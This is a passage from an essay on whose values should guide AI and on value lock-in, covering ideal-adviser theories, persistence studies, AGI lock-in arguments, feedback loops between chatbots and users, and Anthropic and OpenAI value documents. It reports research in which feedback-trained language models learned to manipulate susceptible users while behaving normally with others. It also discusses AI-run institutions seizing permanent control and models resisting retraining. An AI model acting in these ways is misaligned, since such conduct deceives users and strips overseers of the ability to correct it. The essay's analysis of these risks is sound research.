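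Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues later tested the incentive in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training language models to win approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when these were only 2% of users, and behaved normally with the others. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what such training rewards, but not how much real people's values would change.

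### What a better-informed self would want

If Bob believes in conspiracies only because he has seen bad evidence, a better-informed Bob would probably side with his original self. This suggests a fourth answer, which is to follow extrapolated values.

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who reasons without error and knows everything relevant about Lonnie's body and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's account that is what is good for Lonnie.

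The theory depends on what the adviser wants for the actual person, not for himself. Lonnie-Plus doesn't need a guidebook because he already knows the country, but he would want Lonnie to have one. Philosophers therefore call this an ideal-adviser theory.

On this view, the answer for the Russian depends on why his ideals faded. If he learned that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year, a fully informed adviser might want him to keep the land and help them in another way. If he just grew used to comfort, the adviser has learned nothing that counts against the gift. But the adviser must still want something for the peasants or for himself, and information alone may not settle which. An adviser who starts from the young man's concerns and one who starts from the landowner's could know the same facts and still disagree.

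David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that anyone could be fully informed in the way these theories need. To compare possible lives, an adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. But an adviser who remembers a hundred careers can't experience a quiet village life as someone who has known no other life does. He could forget the other lives while living each one, but he would still have to compare them when his memories returned, and his impression of each might depend on which came before it. Sobel also worried that an adviser with vastly greater powers might see an ordinary life as we see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person he was advising would be better off dead.

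Connie Rosati questions the fully informed adviser's authority in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Anyone who could take in that much information would need a different mind and perhaps a different personality, so Lonnie might fairly ask why he should care what this person wants for him. Patients who follow a doctor's more informed advice usually agree with the doctor that the aim is health. Lonnie is asking what to aim at, and he can't assume that his adviser still shares his aims.

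Both objections are strongest against full information. A modest version, which corrects a few definite errors, largely avoids them and handles the milk case well. It helps Aneri much less, because she could know every relevant fact about both careers and still have to choose between two sets of values.

### Extrapolating everyone

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole. He asked what goal a very powerful AI should have, and didn't want its programmers to write their own morality into it. In his simplest illustration, one of two boxes holds a diamond. Someone who wants the diamond and wrongly thinks it is in box A will ask for box A, but in a sense he wants box B.

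The proposal extends this from boxes to values. According to the outline on LessWrong, the AI would predict what an idealised humanity would want if its members knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were "more the people we wished we were". It would then look for desires that converge across humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky wanted the procedure to respond to objections more quickly than it acted on approval. He used "muddle" for cases like Cheragh's, in which a person would regret either choice.

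The phrase about the people we wish we were brings in people's wishes about their own values, which facts can't supply. Pettigrew's Giang values only seriousness but would like to value frivolity a little more, and extrapolation could take that wish into account. But such wishes are no more stable than other values. A man who wishes at twenty that he cared more about money may wish at fifty that he cared less, and the procedure would need a way to choose between the two wishes.

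Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward, one set of values chosen as correct. They doubt anyone could find out what it contains, because nobody can be put into the ideal mental state and asked. An AI would have to predict the answer from what actual people say and do, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to that prediction too. To extrapolate Iris's values, for instance, it would first have to decide whether eating cake every evening is an aim or a mistake.

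### Would reflection converge?

Extrapolated values can guide a decision only if different paths of reflection lead to much the same values. There is some reason to expect this kind of convergence in beliefs. Suppose a juror starts with even odds that a defendant is guilty, then hears one piece of evidence that triples the odds and another that halves them. She ends at 3 to 2, or 60%, whichever she hears first.

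Persuasion needn't work like that. Suppose Lena supports a ban on eating meat at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. One argument moves her halfway from wherever she is towards 1, and another moves her halfway towards 0. If she hears the argument for the ban first, she goes to 0.75 and then 0.375. In the other order, she goes to 0.25 and then 0.625. If she keeps going over the two arguments in turn, she never settles and ends up swinging between one third and two thirds, depending on which argument she considered last.

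Professional philosophers, who reflect on moral arguments for a living, show effects of this kind. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested them in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), using cases in which one person's death would save several others. The order of the cases changed philosophers' verdicts about as much as those of other academics. The effect was no smaller when philosophers had to wait and consider different versions of a case, or when they were experts on the problem. These were quick judgements about artificial cases, and years of argument might remove such effects, but the designers of a procedure meant to simulate years of argument can't assume that.

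*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) also offers evidence of convergence. James Fishkin and colleagues brought over 500 American voters together for a long weekend of briefings and small-group discussion. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. They all read the same balanced briefing, though, and much of the movement may have come from learning facts about the policies. To test whether the conclusions people reach through reflection depend on the path they take, researchers would have to give similar groups different experiences and arguments, or the same ones in a different order, and see whether they still reached similar views.

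Yudkowsky's proposal allows for disagreement by acting only where the extrapolations agree. A person's reflection might, for example, be run in a thousand different orders. If every run ended by condemning slavery, but 600 accepted eating meat and 400 rejected it, the procedure would give an answer about slavery but not about meat. Carroll and colleagues' last objective, which permits only what every possible self would accept, is similarly cautious, and both risk ruling out almost every action.

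How much it leaves depends on what goes into the runs. Someone has to decide which experiences and arguments to include, how much agreement is enough and when to stop, and they will base those decisions on the values they hold at the time.

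## How institutions and power could make values permanent

People who had decided which values should count might want to make their choice last. History gives mixed evidence on whether they could. Some attitudes seem to have survived for centuries without anyone planning it, but many rulers who tried to make a society's values permanent failed within a lifetime or two.

### Hatred in German towns

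When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, many Christians accused Jews of poisoning the wells. Some towns murdered their Jewish residents and others did not. *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) compares this record with antisemitism in the same towns almost six hundred years later. Its main sample contains 325 towns with Jewish communities in both periods.

| Measure | Towns with a Black Death pogrom | Towns without one |
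|---|---|---|
| Pogrom in the 1920s | 8.2% (19 of 232) | 1.1% (1 of 88) |
| Nazi share of the vote, May 1928 | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Attack on the synagogue, 1938 | 93.8% | 79.1% |
| Letters to the Nazi paper *Der Stürmer* per 10,000 people | 0.86 | 0.59 |

They chose the 1928 election because the Nazi Party later toned down its antisemitism to attract middle-class voters. The first row of the table is based on only 20 attacks, and one more attack in a town without a medieval pogrom would have doubled the rate for such towns.

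Towns with and without medieval pogroms might differ in other ways, so the researchers also matched each town to its two nearest neighbours with the opposite history, typically about 20 miles away. The gap in 1920s pogroms was still 8.2 percentage points. Königheim and Wertheim, for example, are 6.4 miles apart, but only Wertheim had a pogrom during the plague. In 1928 the Nazis won 8.1% of the vote in Wertheim and 1.6% in Königheim.

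Voigtländer and Voth think hostility survived because most of these towns were small and few outsiders moved in or married in. Church sculptures and passion plays also sustained it, and the Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated a fourteenth-century attack on its Jews every year until 1968. The link between medieval and later hostility was weaker in towns with a tradition of long-distance trade and in towns that grew fast after 1750. Most towns with a medieval pogrom, 213 of 232, had none in the 1920s.

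### Ploughs and women's work

The economist Ester Boserup suggested in 1970 that old farming methods explain some present differences in beliefs about women. Using a plough takes more upper-body strength than using a hoe and is harder to combine with looking after children. So where people ploughed, men worked in the fields and women worked in or near the home, and people came to regard this as natural. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested the idea by combining records of pre-industrial societies with modern surveys. In the surveys, 3.6% of people in Iceland and 99.6% in Egypt agreed that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Descendants of plough users had less equal attitudes on average, and fewer of the women among them had paid work.

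Societies that already wanted women at home may have been quicker to adopt the plough. To check this, the researchers compared land suited to different cereals. Wheat, barley and rye benefit much more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do, but the two groups give similar yields and people use them in similar ways. The land's suitability for one group or the other should therefore affect gender roles mainly through the plough. This test also suggested that the plough influenced gender roles.

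A third test compared children of immigrants raised in the same country, with the same laws and labour market. Those whose ancestors had used the plough still held less egalitarian views, so the difference doesn't come only from institutions. *Persistence* (2023), a review that replicates seven studies of this kind, points out that it could come from genes as well as upbringing.

The review rates the evidence for a lasting link as moderate for the pogroms and weak for the plough. In the plough study, one standard deviation more ancestral plough use goes with 0.32 standard deviations less female employment, but the result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing just two outcomes. Across all seven studies, the average link was 0.28 standard deviations, or 0.11 in analyses that tried to isolate a causal effect. A simple correlation of 0.28 would account for about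 8% of the variation between places.

Even a perfect correlation between past and present would not mean that values had stayed the same. Suppose 10%, 20% and 30% of women in three countries had paid jobs in 1900, and the figures are now 50%, 60% and 70%. Each figure rose by 40 percentage points, so the correlation is 1, yet women's lives have changed greatly in all three countries. Persistence studies show that the past still affects how places differ, but value lock-in requires values to stay the same.

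### When neighbours look alike

Places near each other tend to have similar climates, religions and incomes, so a study of 300 towns may contain much less independent information than a study of 300 unrelated cases. Kelly argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* that this makes many persistence results look far more certain than they are. In a later paper with the same title, Conley and Kelly (2024) illustrated the problem with 250 imaginary towns. They gave each town two random numbers, a "historical" one and a "modern" one, generated separately but so that neighbouring towns had similar values. A standard test should find a significant link between the two about 5% of the time, but it found one 38% of the time.

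Conley and Kelly then reanalysed a leading result from each of 30 published studies, allowing for broad geographical trends and for similarity between neighbouring places. Only two results remained significant at the usual 5% level. The p-value, which is the probability of finding a link at least this strong if none exists, was 0.07 for the pogroms and 0.18 for the plough. They stress that this doesn't disprove the effects, because the data may be too poor to distinguish a real legacy from a coincidence of geography.

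*Persistence* (Voth 2020), a survey by one of the two researchers behind the pogrom study, questions such criticisms and concludes that persistence is real. Voth finds it puzzling that, in one well-known paper, a region's technology in 1000 BC predicts its present income but is a poor predictor of its technology in the year 0 or 1500. He has more confidence in studies that, like his own, measure nearly the same attitude at both the earlier and later dates. Comparing towns 20 miles apart also removes much of the broad regional pattern that worries Kelly, though each pair of towns can still resemble other pairs nearby.

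In another challenge to the pogrom study, Joseph Francis used large language models to recode its historical sources and argued that the results were fragile. Voigtländer and Voth (2026) reply in *Persistence Perpetuated* that Francis changed about 8% of the codings, often because of mistakes about language or history, and that a combined measure of interwar antisemitism is still strongly linked to medieval pogroms in his version of the data.

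Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn asked when traditions last, in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021). Grandparents' customs are a better guide when conditions have changed little since their time. Giuliano and Nunn used climate reconstructions to measure how much temperatures varied from one generation to the next, between 500 and 1900, where each population's ancestors lived. Populations whose ancestors lived in steadier climates now attach more importance to tradition and have kept more of their old practices in marriage and women's work. This finding is also uncertain, with a p-value of 0.07 in Conley and Kelly's reanalysis. But it fits the weaker persistence in German trading towns, and it suggests that anyone who wanted to preserve a society's values would also have to control how much its surroundings changed.

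### How earlier attempts ended

A ruler's projects often end when the ruler dies. In the fourteenth century BC, the pharaoh Akhenaten replaced Egypt's traditional religion with the worship of a single god, the sun disc. Within a few years of his death, the court of the young Tutankhamun had restored the old gods.

Rulers have not been able to make their values permanent by choosing an heir, because an heir has values of his own. Francisco Franco, Spain's dictator, picked Prince Juan Carlos to succeed him and assured Spaniards in 1969 that everything was "tied up, and well tied up". After Franco died in 1975, the new king supported a transition to democracy, and voters approved a democratic constitution in 1978.

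Other regimes lasted until outsiders intervened. Nazi leaders meant their regime to last a thousand years, but foreign armies destroyed it after twelve. Japan's shoguns banned Christianity in 1614 and later closed the country to most foreigners until American warships arrived in 1853. In 1865, villagers near Nagasaki told a French priest that their families had kept the faith in secret. The shoguns had controlled what people did in public for two and a half centuries, but they had not eliminated Christian belief.

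Conditions can also change so much that a value becomes too hard to maintain. The medieval Church condemned lending money at interest. As trade grew and merchants needed credit, theologians accepted more and more exceptions, until little of the ban was left.

All these regimes also depended on many people to carry out orders. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's government. The security forces had prepared to stop them but stood back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

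Removing one of these dangers would not make values permanent. If an institution has a constant probability h of losing its values in any year, the probability that it keeps them for t years is (1 − h)ᵗ. With h at 0.35%, it has about an even chance of keeping them for 200 years. If four equally serious dangers make up that 0.35% and the institution eliminates three of them, h falls to about 0.09%, which gives it an even chance of keeping its values for about 800 years. An even chance of keeping them for a million years would require h to be about 0.00007%, which is 5,000 times lower than at the start.

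### What advanced AI could change

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can, might remove all the old limits at once. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman develop the argument in more detail in *AGI and Lock-in* and conclude that an institution run by such AI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years. Their conclusion is about feasibility. It rests on several assumptions, and someone would still have to want to do it.

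First, a goal stored on computers can survive without gradual errors. People pass on values imperfectly. If 95% of those who hold a value pass it on to the next generation and nobody else adopts it, only 29% of the original share remains after 24 generations, or about 600 years. But computers can compare copies of a file and repair errors. Suppose an institution keeps eleven copies, each digit in each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong in a year, and the institution corrects every digit once a year to match the majority. A digit is lost only if at least six copies of it go wrong in the same year. The chance of this happening to a given digit within a million years is about 0.04%.

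The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a war or a hacker could damage every copy at once. More importantly, people can reinterpret a text even if every word is preserved. The US Supreme Court allowed racial segregation in 1896 and rejected it in public schools in 1954 under the same constitutional promise of equal protection. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore suggest storing whole minds, either AI systems or detailed computer simulations of human brains. The institution could wake an original mind, ask it how its values apply to a new case, and then reset it so that the experience didn't change it.

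All of this assumes that developers can solve the problem of AI alignment, which means giving an AI system the goals they intend. If they can't, values might still become permanent, but they could be values that no human chose. Alignment therefore affects whose values would last more than whether any would. Lock-in would fail only if AI systems' goals kept shifting and nobody could stop them from shifting.

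The second assumption is that AI can enforce the values without human cooperation. A government with AI soldiers, police and officials would not have to fear a night like the one in Leipzig. It would not need an heir either, because the same systems could serve indefinitely. This assumption matters a great deal because a regime that still needed a few thousand human engineers would have to keep them and their successors loyal. Machines that never disobey would also endanger their owner, because anyone who stole control of them would gain the whole state.

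The third advantage is that no rival could overthrow the institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that it has the backing of most of the world's economic and military power, whether by conquest or agreement. Without this backing, the other two advantages would matter much less, because a stronger rival could overthrow the institution however well it preserved its values. A world of several AI-run states, each with fixed values, might be stable if none could defeat another, but that would depend on defence staying easier than attack.

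New conditions would still arise, but an AI system could adapt its methods to them without changing its goals. A theologian who accepts an exception to the ban on interest may come to care less about the ban, but a system that worked as its designers intended would keep the same goals after making such an exception.

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) widened the argument to include rulers who could change their values but never do. If people could live indefinitely, a ruler's death would no longer bring in a successor with other ideas. If they could alter their own minds, they might make their convictions permanent. They might also design the digital beings that come after them and choose what those beings care about. Each of these routes makes it harder for new generations to replace old views, and none requires a single world government. The AI systems people use every day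 might also hold values in place without anyone intending it.

### Hanson's objection and other doubts

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that MacAskill's book confuses two different processes. In one, a power with stable values takes over the world and imposes them. In the other, nobody is in charge, but some values help the groups that hold them to grow, fight or attract migrants, and competition gradually makes these values universal. The two processes call for opposite precautions, because an authority strong enough to restrain competition would protect against the second but could itself carry out the first.

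MacAskill acknowledges part of this problem in his "lock-in paradox", in which people have to fix some institutions, such as those protecting free speech, to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. He also suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson replies that bodies able to enforce such rules, or to oversee centuries of moral reflection, might bring about a takeover sooner than competition would make values uniform. His objection to these proposals is serious, but it doesn't show that lock-in is impossible.

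Hanson also doubts that the first process is likely. He argues that immortality doesn't keep values stable, and that software that could last forever changes constantly and decays. Nor, he argues, does immortality give anyone control of the world, since it is easy to imagine many immortals competing. He thinks a takeover could happen only if a single AI system improved so quickly that it outstripped everyone else, which he considers improbable.

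Defenders can answer the point about software, because programs mostly change when their owners update them and mostly decay when the systems around them change. An owner with the desire and power to keep the programs and those systems the same could prevent much of this. *AGI and Lock-in* also allows for powerful states agreeing to set up a permanent institution after decades of gradual progress, so its argument does not depend on a takeover by one system after a sudden leap. But states with conflicting values would have to agree on terms that none of them could ever revise, and they might well refuse.

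Some readers find it far-fetched that values or institutions could become permanent. In the comments on Eric Schliesser's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), a Wisconsin resident says that elections for the state legislature hardly reflect what voters want and that there seems to be no way out, but still sees a large gap between a bad system with no visible end and one that will last forever. Another reader finds it laughable that values can be changed now but will soon be fixed for millions of years, and suspects that people like to think their own time is special.

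Even a tiny risk of collapse each year, if it stays constant, eventually ends an institution, which is a reason to doubt that any institution could make values permanent. People who think one could have to argue that the risk would keep falling, for instance because the institution had already eliminated its rivals. Claims that our own time is unusually influential also need strong evidence, but some periods are unusual. If a technology for preserving values appears only once, the people alive at the time will have an influence that nobody before them had.

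Schliesser's own criticism is that MacAskill has no account of how to deal with people who deeply disagree with him about morality, including those who are closed-minded or wary of moral experiments. Such people will resist when others try to shape the future in ways they find repugnant. Such resistance helped end many past regimes, but it would be a weaker safeguard against a government that no longer needed its citizens as workers or soldiers.

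## How AI systems that learn from people could hold values in place

Even if no one seizes power or intends it, AI could also make values harder to change. Developers train chatbots on what people write and on which answers they prefer. People ask the chatbots for advice, and the answers influence some of their opinions. Developers then train the next version on newer messages and ratings, which partly reflect what the last version told people.

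Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that a feedback loop between AI systems and the people they learn from could entrench what those people already believe and value, and leave a whole population confident of something false. For example, suppose most parents in a country lean slightly towards strict schooling. A mother asks a chatbot about it, and the chatbot answers that strictness is usually best because it has learned from messages by parents like these. She takes this as a second opinion and becomes surer of her view, as do thousands of others. The next version learns from their more confident messages and gives a firmer answer, although nobody has learned anything new about schools.

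### Counting the same evidence twice

Their mathematical model has one AI system and a group of people, all estimating the same unknown number. Each person keeps taking measurements, which are right on average but contain random errors. Her private estimate is the average of her own measurements. She also forms a combined estimate, which takes account of the system's output, and the system bases its estimate on everyone's combined estimates.

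People give more weight to more confident estimates, adjusted for trust. If a person's trust in the system is 1, she accepts its stated confidence in full, and if it is 0.1, she gives its estimate a tenth of that weight. She mistakenly treats the system's estimate as independent evidence when part of it came from her. She therefore counts her own measurements twice, the system learns from the result, and everyone counts those measurements again.

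The combined estimates never settle on the truth if:

(N − 1) × t₁ × t₂ > 1

Here N − 1 is the number of people (N includes the system), t₁ is the system's trust in each person and t₂ is each person's trust in the system. With 100 people and equal trust on both sides, the boundary is a trust of 0.1, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If each person becomes one unit more confident for no good reason, the system's confidence rises by 100 × 0.1 = 10 units, which in turn raises each person's confidence by 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit, the same as the original increase. With a trust of 0.11, the increase becomes 1.21 units after one round and about 6.7 after ten. With a trust of 0.09, it becomes 0.81 units after one round and about 0.12 after ten.

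Above the threshold, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while real evidence grows by only one measurement per person per step. New measurements soon barely affect the estimates, and errors in the earliest ones largely determine where the estimates settle. In simulations by Qiu and colleagues, the group converged on the truth when the product was 0.9 and on a false value in all 15 runs when it was 1.1.

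The theorem is printed as a claim that people's private estimates fail to reach the truth. That can't be right, because the average of unbiased measurements converges on the truth as they accumulate, regardless of what anyone trusts. The proof in the appendix is about the combined estimates, and the result does hold for those. A person could therefore have ample evidence of the truth in her own records and still be confident of something false. But her error may be small, because in a large group just above the threshold, the combined estimate still averages many people's early measurements and may already be nearly right when it stops improving.

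Qiu and colleagues consider the threshold easy to pass, but whether it is depends on how trust changes with group size. They point out that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. If the system divided a total trust of 1 equally among its users, (N − 1) × t₁ would always be 1, and the product would exceed 1 only if people trusted the system more than themselves. People can also check facts, and developers can train systems on things other than opinions, such as problems whose answers a computer can verify.

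The model also assumes that there is a truth to measure. This assumption fits beliefs that support values, such as the belief that strict schooling helps children learn, better than the values themselves. But the loop can affect people even when they aren't wrong about a fact. A father could become surer that children ought to obey just because a chatbot repeated his neighbours' opinion to him in an expert tone.

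### Simulated debaters and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. The language model GPT-4.1 Nano played both 100 people, with opinions from an online debating forum, and an authority they consulted. The simulated people believed the authority was an expert, but its only information was the group's own opinions. One of the four topics was whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier from the US Supreme Court. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions began in two camps with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly everyone was close to 0.9. On each of the four topics, the group ended near 0.9 or 0.1.

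The instructions made some of this likely by telling the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex, which discourages moderate answers. Since one model played every part, the group may have drifted towards that model's leanings. The simulation also introduced no new evidence, so it couldn't test whether people who had converged on a false belief would give it up.

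For evidence about real people, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They removed messages that looked automated, extracted more than five million concepts from the rest and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main tests used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They scored the diversity of users' messages from 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated. The score would be 0.5 if, in a tree of a million concepts, the smallest branch containing any two concepts from the messages always held 1,000.

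| Test on concepts about morality, politics or religion | Result |
|---|---|
| Trend over time among users of GPT-4 | Diversity fell |
| Trend over time among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Diversity rose |
| Change in the trend at three switches to a newer version | Turned downwards each time |
| Heavy users after a switch, compared with their earlier messages | Lower diversity, but not statistically significant (p = 0.07) |

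When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell among users of both models. Other measures of diversity gave mixed results for the last GPT-3.5 switch, and one suggested an increase. Qiu and colleagues suggest that diversity may sometimes rise because people find more uses for a chatbot as they get to know it. They also consider whether people moved some kinds of task from one model to the other, but doubt that this explains the difference on moral and political concepts.

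The downward turns in diversity when one model version replaced another are the best evidence for the loop, because most other influences on users change gradually. But a new version doesn't differ from the old one only in having learned from more recent users. If the new version refused more questions about religion, for example, people would ask fewer of them, and diversity could fall without a loop. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know why the drops occurred and that other events at the time could have affected the results.

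The scores also measure which topics people write about rather than their opinions on them. Two users who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate contribute the same concept, so a population could come to agree completely while its diversity score stayed the same. The score could also fall because people discussed fewer topics, even if they disagreed about them as much as before. Qiu and colleagues call for randomised trials, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users. Such a trial could ask people for their opinions directly.

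### An assistant with an old record of its user

The loop can also run between one person and an assistant with a memory of their past conversations. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models this case. Suppose Nadia's assistant has learned from years of messages how much she cares about asking permission before posting photographs of other people. Her friends' complaints then teach her that asking matters more as software gets better at recognising faces. The assistant still bases its advice on how much she used to care, which makes it harder for her to change.

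Let V be Nadia's present value on some scale, M the assistant's record of it and E the value that would suit current conditions best. Leaving out chance and the influence of friends, each step changes V and M as follows:

change in V = a(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here a is the assistant's influence on Nadia, w is how fast she learns from experience and λ is how fast the assistant updates its record. If E moves at a steady speed v, V and M end up moving at the same speed behind it. For M to keep up, λ(V − M) must equal v, so the record trails Nadia by v/λ. For Nadia to keep up, her learning must exceed the assistant's pull by v, which means that w × lag − a × v/λ = v. Solving this gives:

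lag = (a + λ)/(λ × w) × v

With λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002, the results are:

| Assistant's influence (a) | Nadia's lag | Steps she is behind | Lag of the assistant's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 20 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 120 | 0.26 |

The record is always 0.02 behind Nadia, however far behind she is herself. The assistant seems to understand her equally well in every row, so she has little reason to suspect a problem. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In their model, people use an assistant less when its record of them is out of date, but with a gap this small and the model's usual settings, Nadia would use hers 99.8% of the time.

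Tomašev and colleagues prove that under steady change, more influence always makes the outcome worse, so the best level is none. This conclusion depends partly on the model's assumptions that E is the right target and that the assistant can pull Nadia only towards her past. An assistant that explained how face recognition works might help her learn faster. If it doubled w to 0.1, her lag at a = 0.1 would fall back to 0.04, the same as with no assistant. And if society were coming to accept something terrible, such as the persecution of a minority, a longer lag would be a protection. They acknowledge that their model can't distinguish good changes from harmful ones.

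The numbers are also assumed, not estimated from data. The Hong Kong experiment on moral judgements suggests that *a* can be above zero, but its chatbot did not argue from a record of the participants' past values.

Even with a = 0.5, Nadia's values move as fast as the target does, so they are delayed rather than locked in. After a sudden change, a strong assistant makes recovery much slower, but in the basic model people always recover eventually. The effect is worse if conditions depend on what people value, as laws and institutions do. If institutions follow public opinion at a rate of 0.05 per step, society moves at a fraction of the speed that outside pressures alone would produce: half when a = 0, a third when a = 0.1 and a seventh when a = 0.5. The simulations also keep the same people throughout, although new generations cause much of the change in a society's values. A twenty-year-old's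 assistant would have no record of what people valued forty years earlier, unless it had learned this from older users.

One remedy is for the assistant to update its record faster. With λ = 0.5 and a = 0.5, Nadia's lag would fall from 0.24 to 0.08. But the assistant would then also be quick to adopt changes caused by a swindler or a bad week. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest reducing the assistant's influence whenever the user falls far behind the target. That would require detecting how far behind the user is, and measuring this directly would require already knowing which values are right.

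### When the values are written down

Developers also write down values for their systems, and Tomašev and colleagues extend their model to include a fixed set of these. Suppose the values 1 and −1 suit two communities best, the developer's values are at 0, a and λ are both 0.1, and w is 0.05. If the developer's values pull on the assistant's record as strongly as the user's own values do, the communities settle at 0.5 and −0.5, even if they never talk to each other. If the best values then kept moving, people would follow at only half the speed, and their lag would grow without limit. A fixed set of values is therefore closer to lock-in than a slowly updated record is.

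*The Specification Trap* argues that fixed values also go out of date because AI systems change the world those values were written for. For example, a rule might require an assistant to get a user's consent before it acts. Once people have grown fond of their assistants, they may approve things they would have refused from a stranger. The assistant would still follow the rule, but the rule would no longer protect people's independence as its writers intended.

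One way to avoid fixing present values in an AI system is to revise its rules regularly. *The Specification Trap* objects that this only replaces one fixed account of human values with a newer one. It proposes a system whose values, including the concepts it uses to understand them, develop through continuing contact with people, but leaves open whether this can be done. The objection seems too strong, since a tax code is also fixed between budgets and can still serve well if legislators revise it often enough. A system whose values developed continuously would also be easier to manipulate, and without a fixed text, people would find it harder to tell whether its values had got worse.

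*Constructive Alignment* instead proposes regulating how AI influences people's preferences, so that these develop without manipulation and in ways people endorse on reflection. These standards are also values, and future generations might want to change them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Anthropic uses *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) to train its Claude models. OpenAI's counterpart for its GPT models is the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

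Both companies expect to revise what they have written. According to The Decoder, Anthropic calls its constitution a "living document" and asked for comments from experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology, and from earlier Claude models. The constitution mostly explains Anthropic's reasons instead of listing rules because, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), models should be able to apply broad principles to new situations. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes the exceptions as hard constraints, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons. OpenAI published its current version only ten weeks after the previous one. *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (Infobae, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans further changes based on research, experience and public comments.

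Tomašev and colleagues think that relying on judgement should work better than relying on rules when circumstances change. But a model's judgement comes from its training, so it may reflect present-day values that nobody has noticed. A critic can find a written rule and ask the company to remove it, but this is harder with a habit of judgement.

Revising the text would achieve little if models resisted retraining. Anthropic therefore ranks safety, which includes not undermining human oversight, above its other priorities. OpenAI has added a section requiring models to support oversight, correction and shutdown. These policies keep the values open to change, but the companies make the changes and the public can only comment.

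Anthropic wants Claude to act in ways that people from many traditions could accept, and to be wary of flattening the differences between them. OpenAI wants its models to adapt their style to the user's language and culture but to stay neutral on politics unless the user asks for a particular viewpoint. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes an example in which a user says in one conversation that they are a committed Democrat and in a later one asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should still give both sides. That would weaken the loop in which an assistant repeats a user's opinions back to them. It would do less to stop values from converging across a population, because millions of people would read similar balanced summaries. In the calculation with two communities, a neutral set of values drew them together.

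OpenAI has the more explicit rules about human agency. It warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". A model may predict what a user would want after more thought and raise the considerations behind that prediction, but it must not treat the prediction as the user's decision, so it could not act on it without asking. Infobae describes another example, in which a model helps someone compare job offers. The model can use a preference for regular hours that the person mentioned earlier if it states this assumption and lets the person correct it. Nadia's assistant would hold her back less if it did this, because she could see that its record of her was out of date.

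The Spec also gives a person's later instructions priority over earlier ones. If someone has told the model not to let them order sweets, it should check with them before ordering any, but go ahead if they insist. Thezvi thinks people should be able to make commitments that are harder for them to reverse, as the young Russian nobleman tried to do. Anthropic also wants Claude to help people reason well and to respect their choices, but it relies more on Claude's character to judge what this requires.

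These statements describe what the companies want. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes. To find out whether assistants hold values in place, researchers would have to follow people for years and see whether those who use assistants change their minds less often than similar people who don't.

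## Whether one generation may bind the next

If people could fix their values for later generations, they would still have to ask whether they had the right. Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another when he was the American minister in Paris, where the French were designing a new government. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, he concluded that it does not.

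### Jefferson's nineteen years

Jefferson started from a principle he considered self-evident, that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use something and enjoy what it produces without using it up. His argument runs as follows:

1. The dead have no powers or rights over the earth.
2. When a landowner dies, his land returns to society, and his heirs or creditors get it only because society's laws give it to them. He therefore has no natural right to burden it with debts that outlast him. If he had, he could spend the income of several generations in advance, and the land would really belong to the dead.
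3. A society has no rights beyond those of its members, so a whole generation can't leave such burdens either.
4. Governments deal only with persons and property, and the living are masters of both. Constitutions and laws therefore expire with the people who made them.

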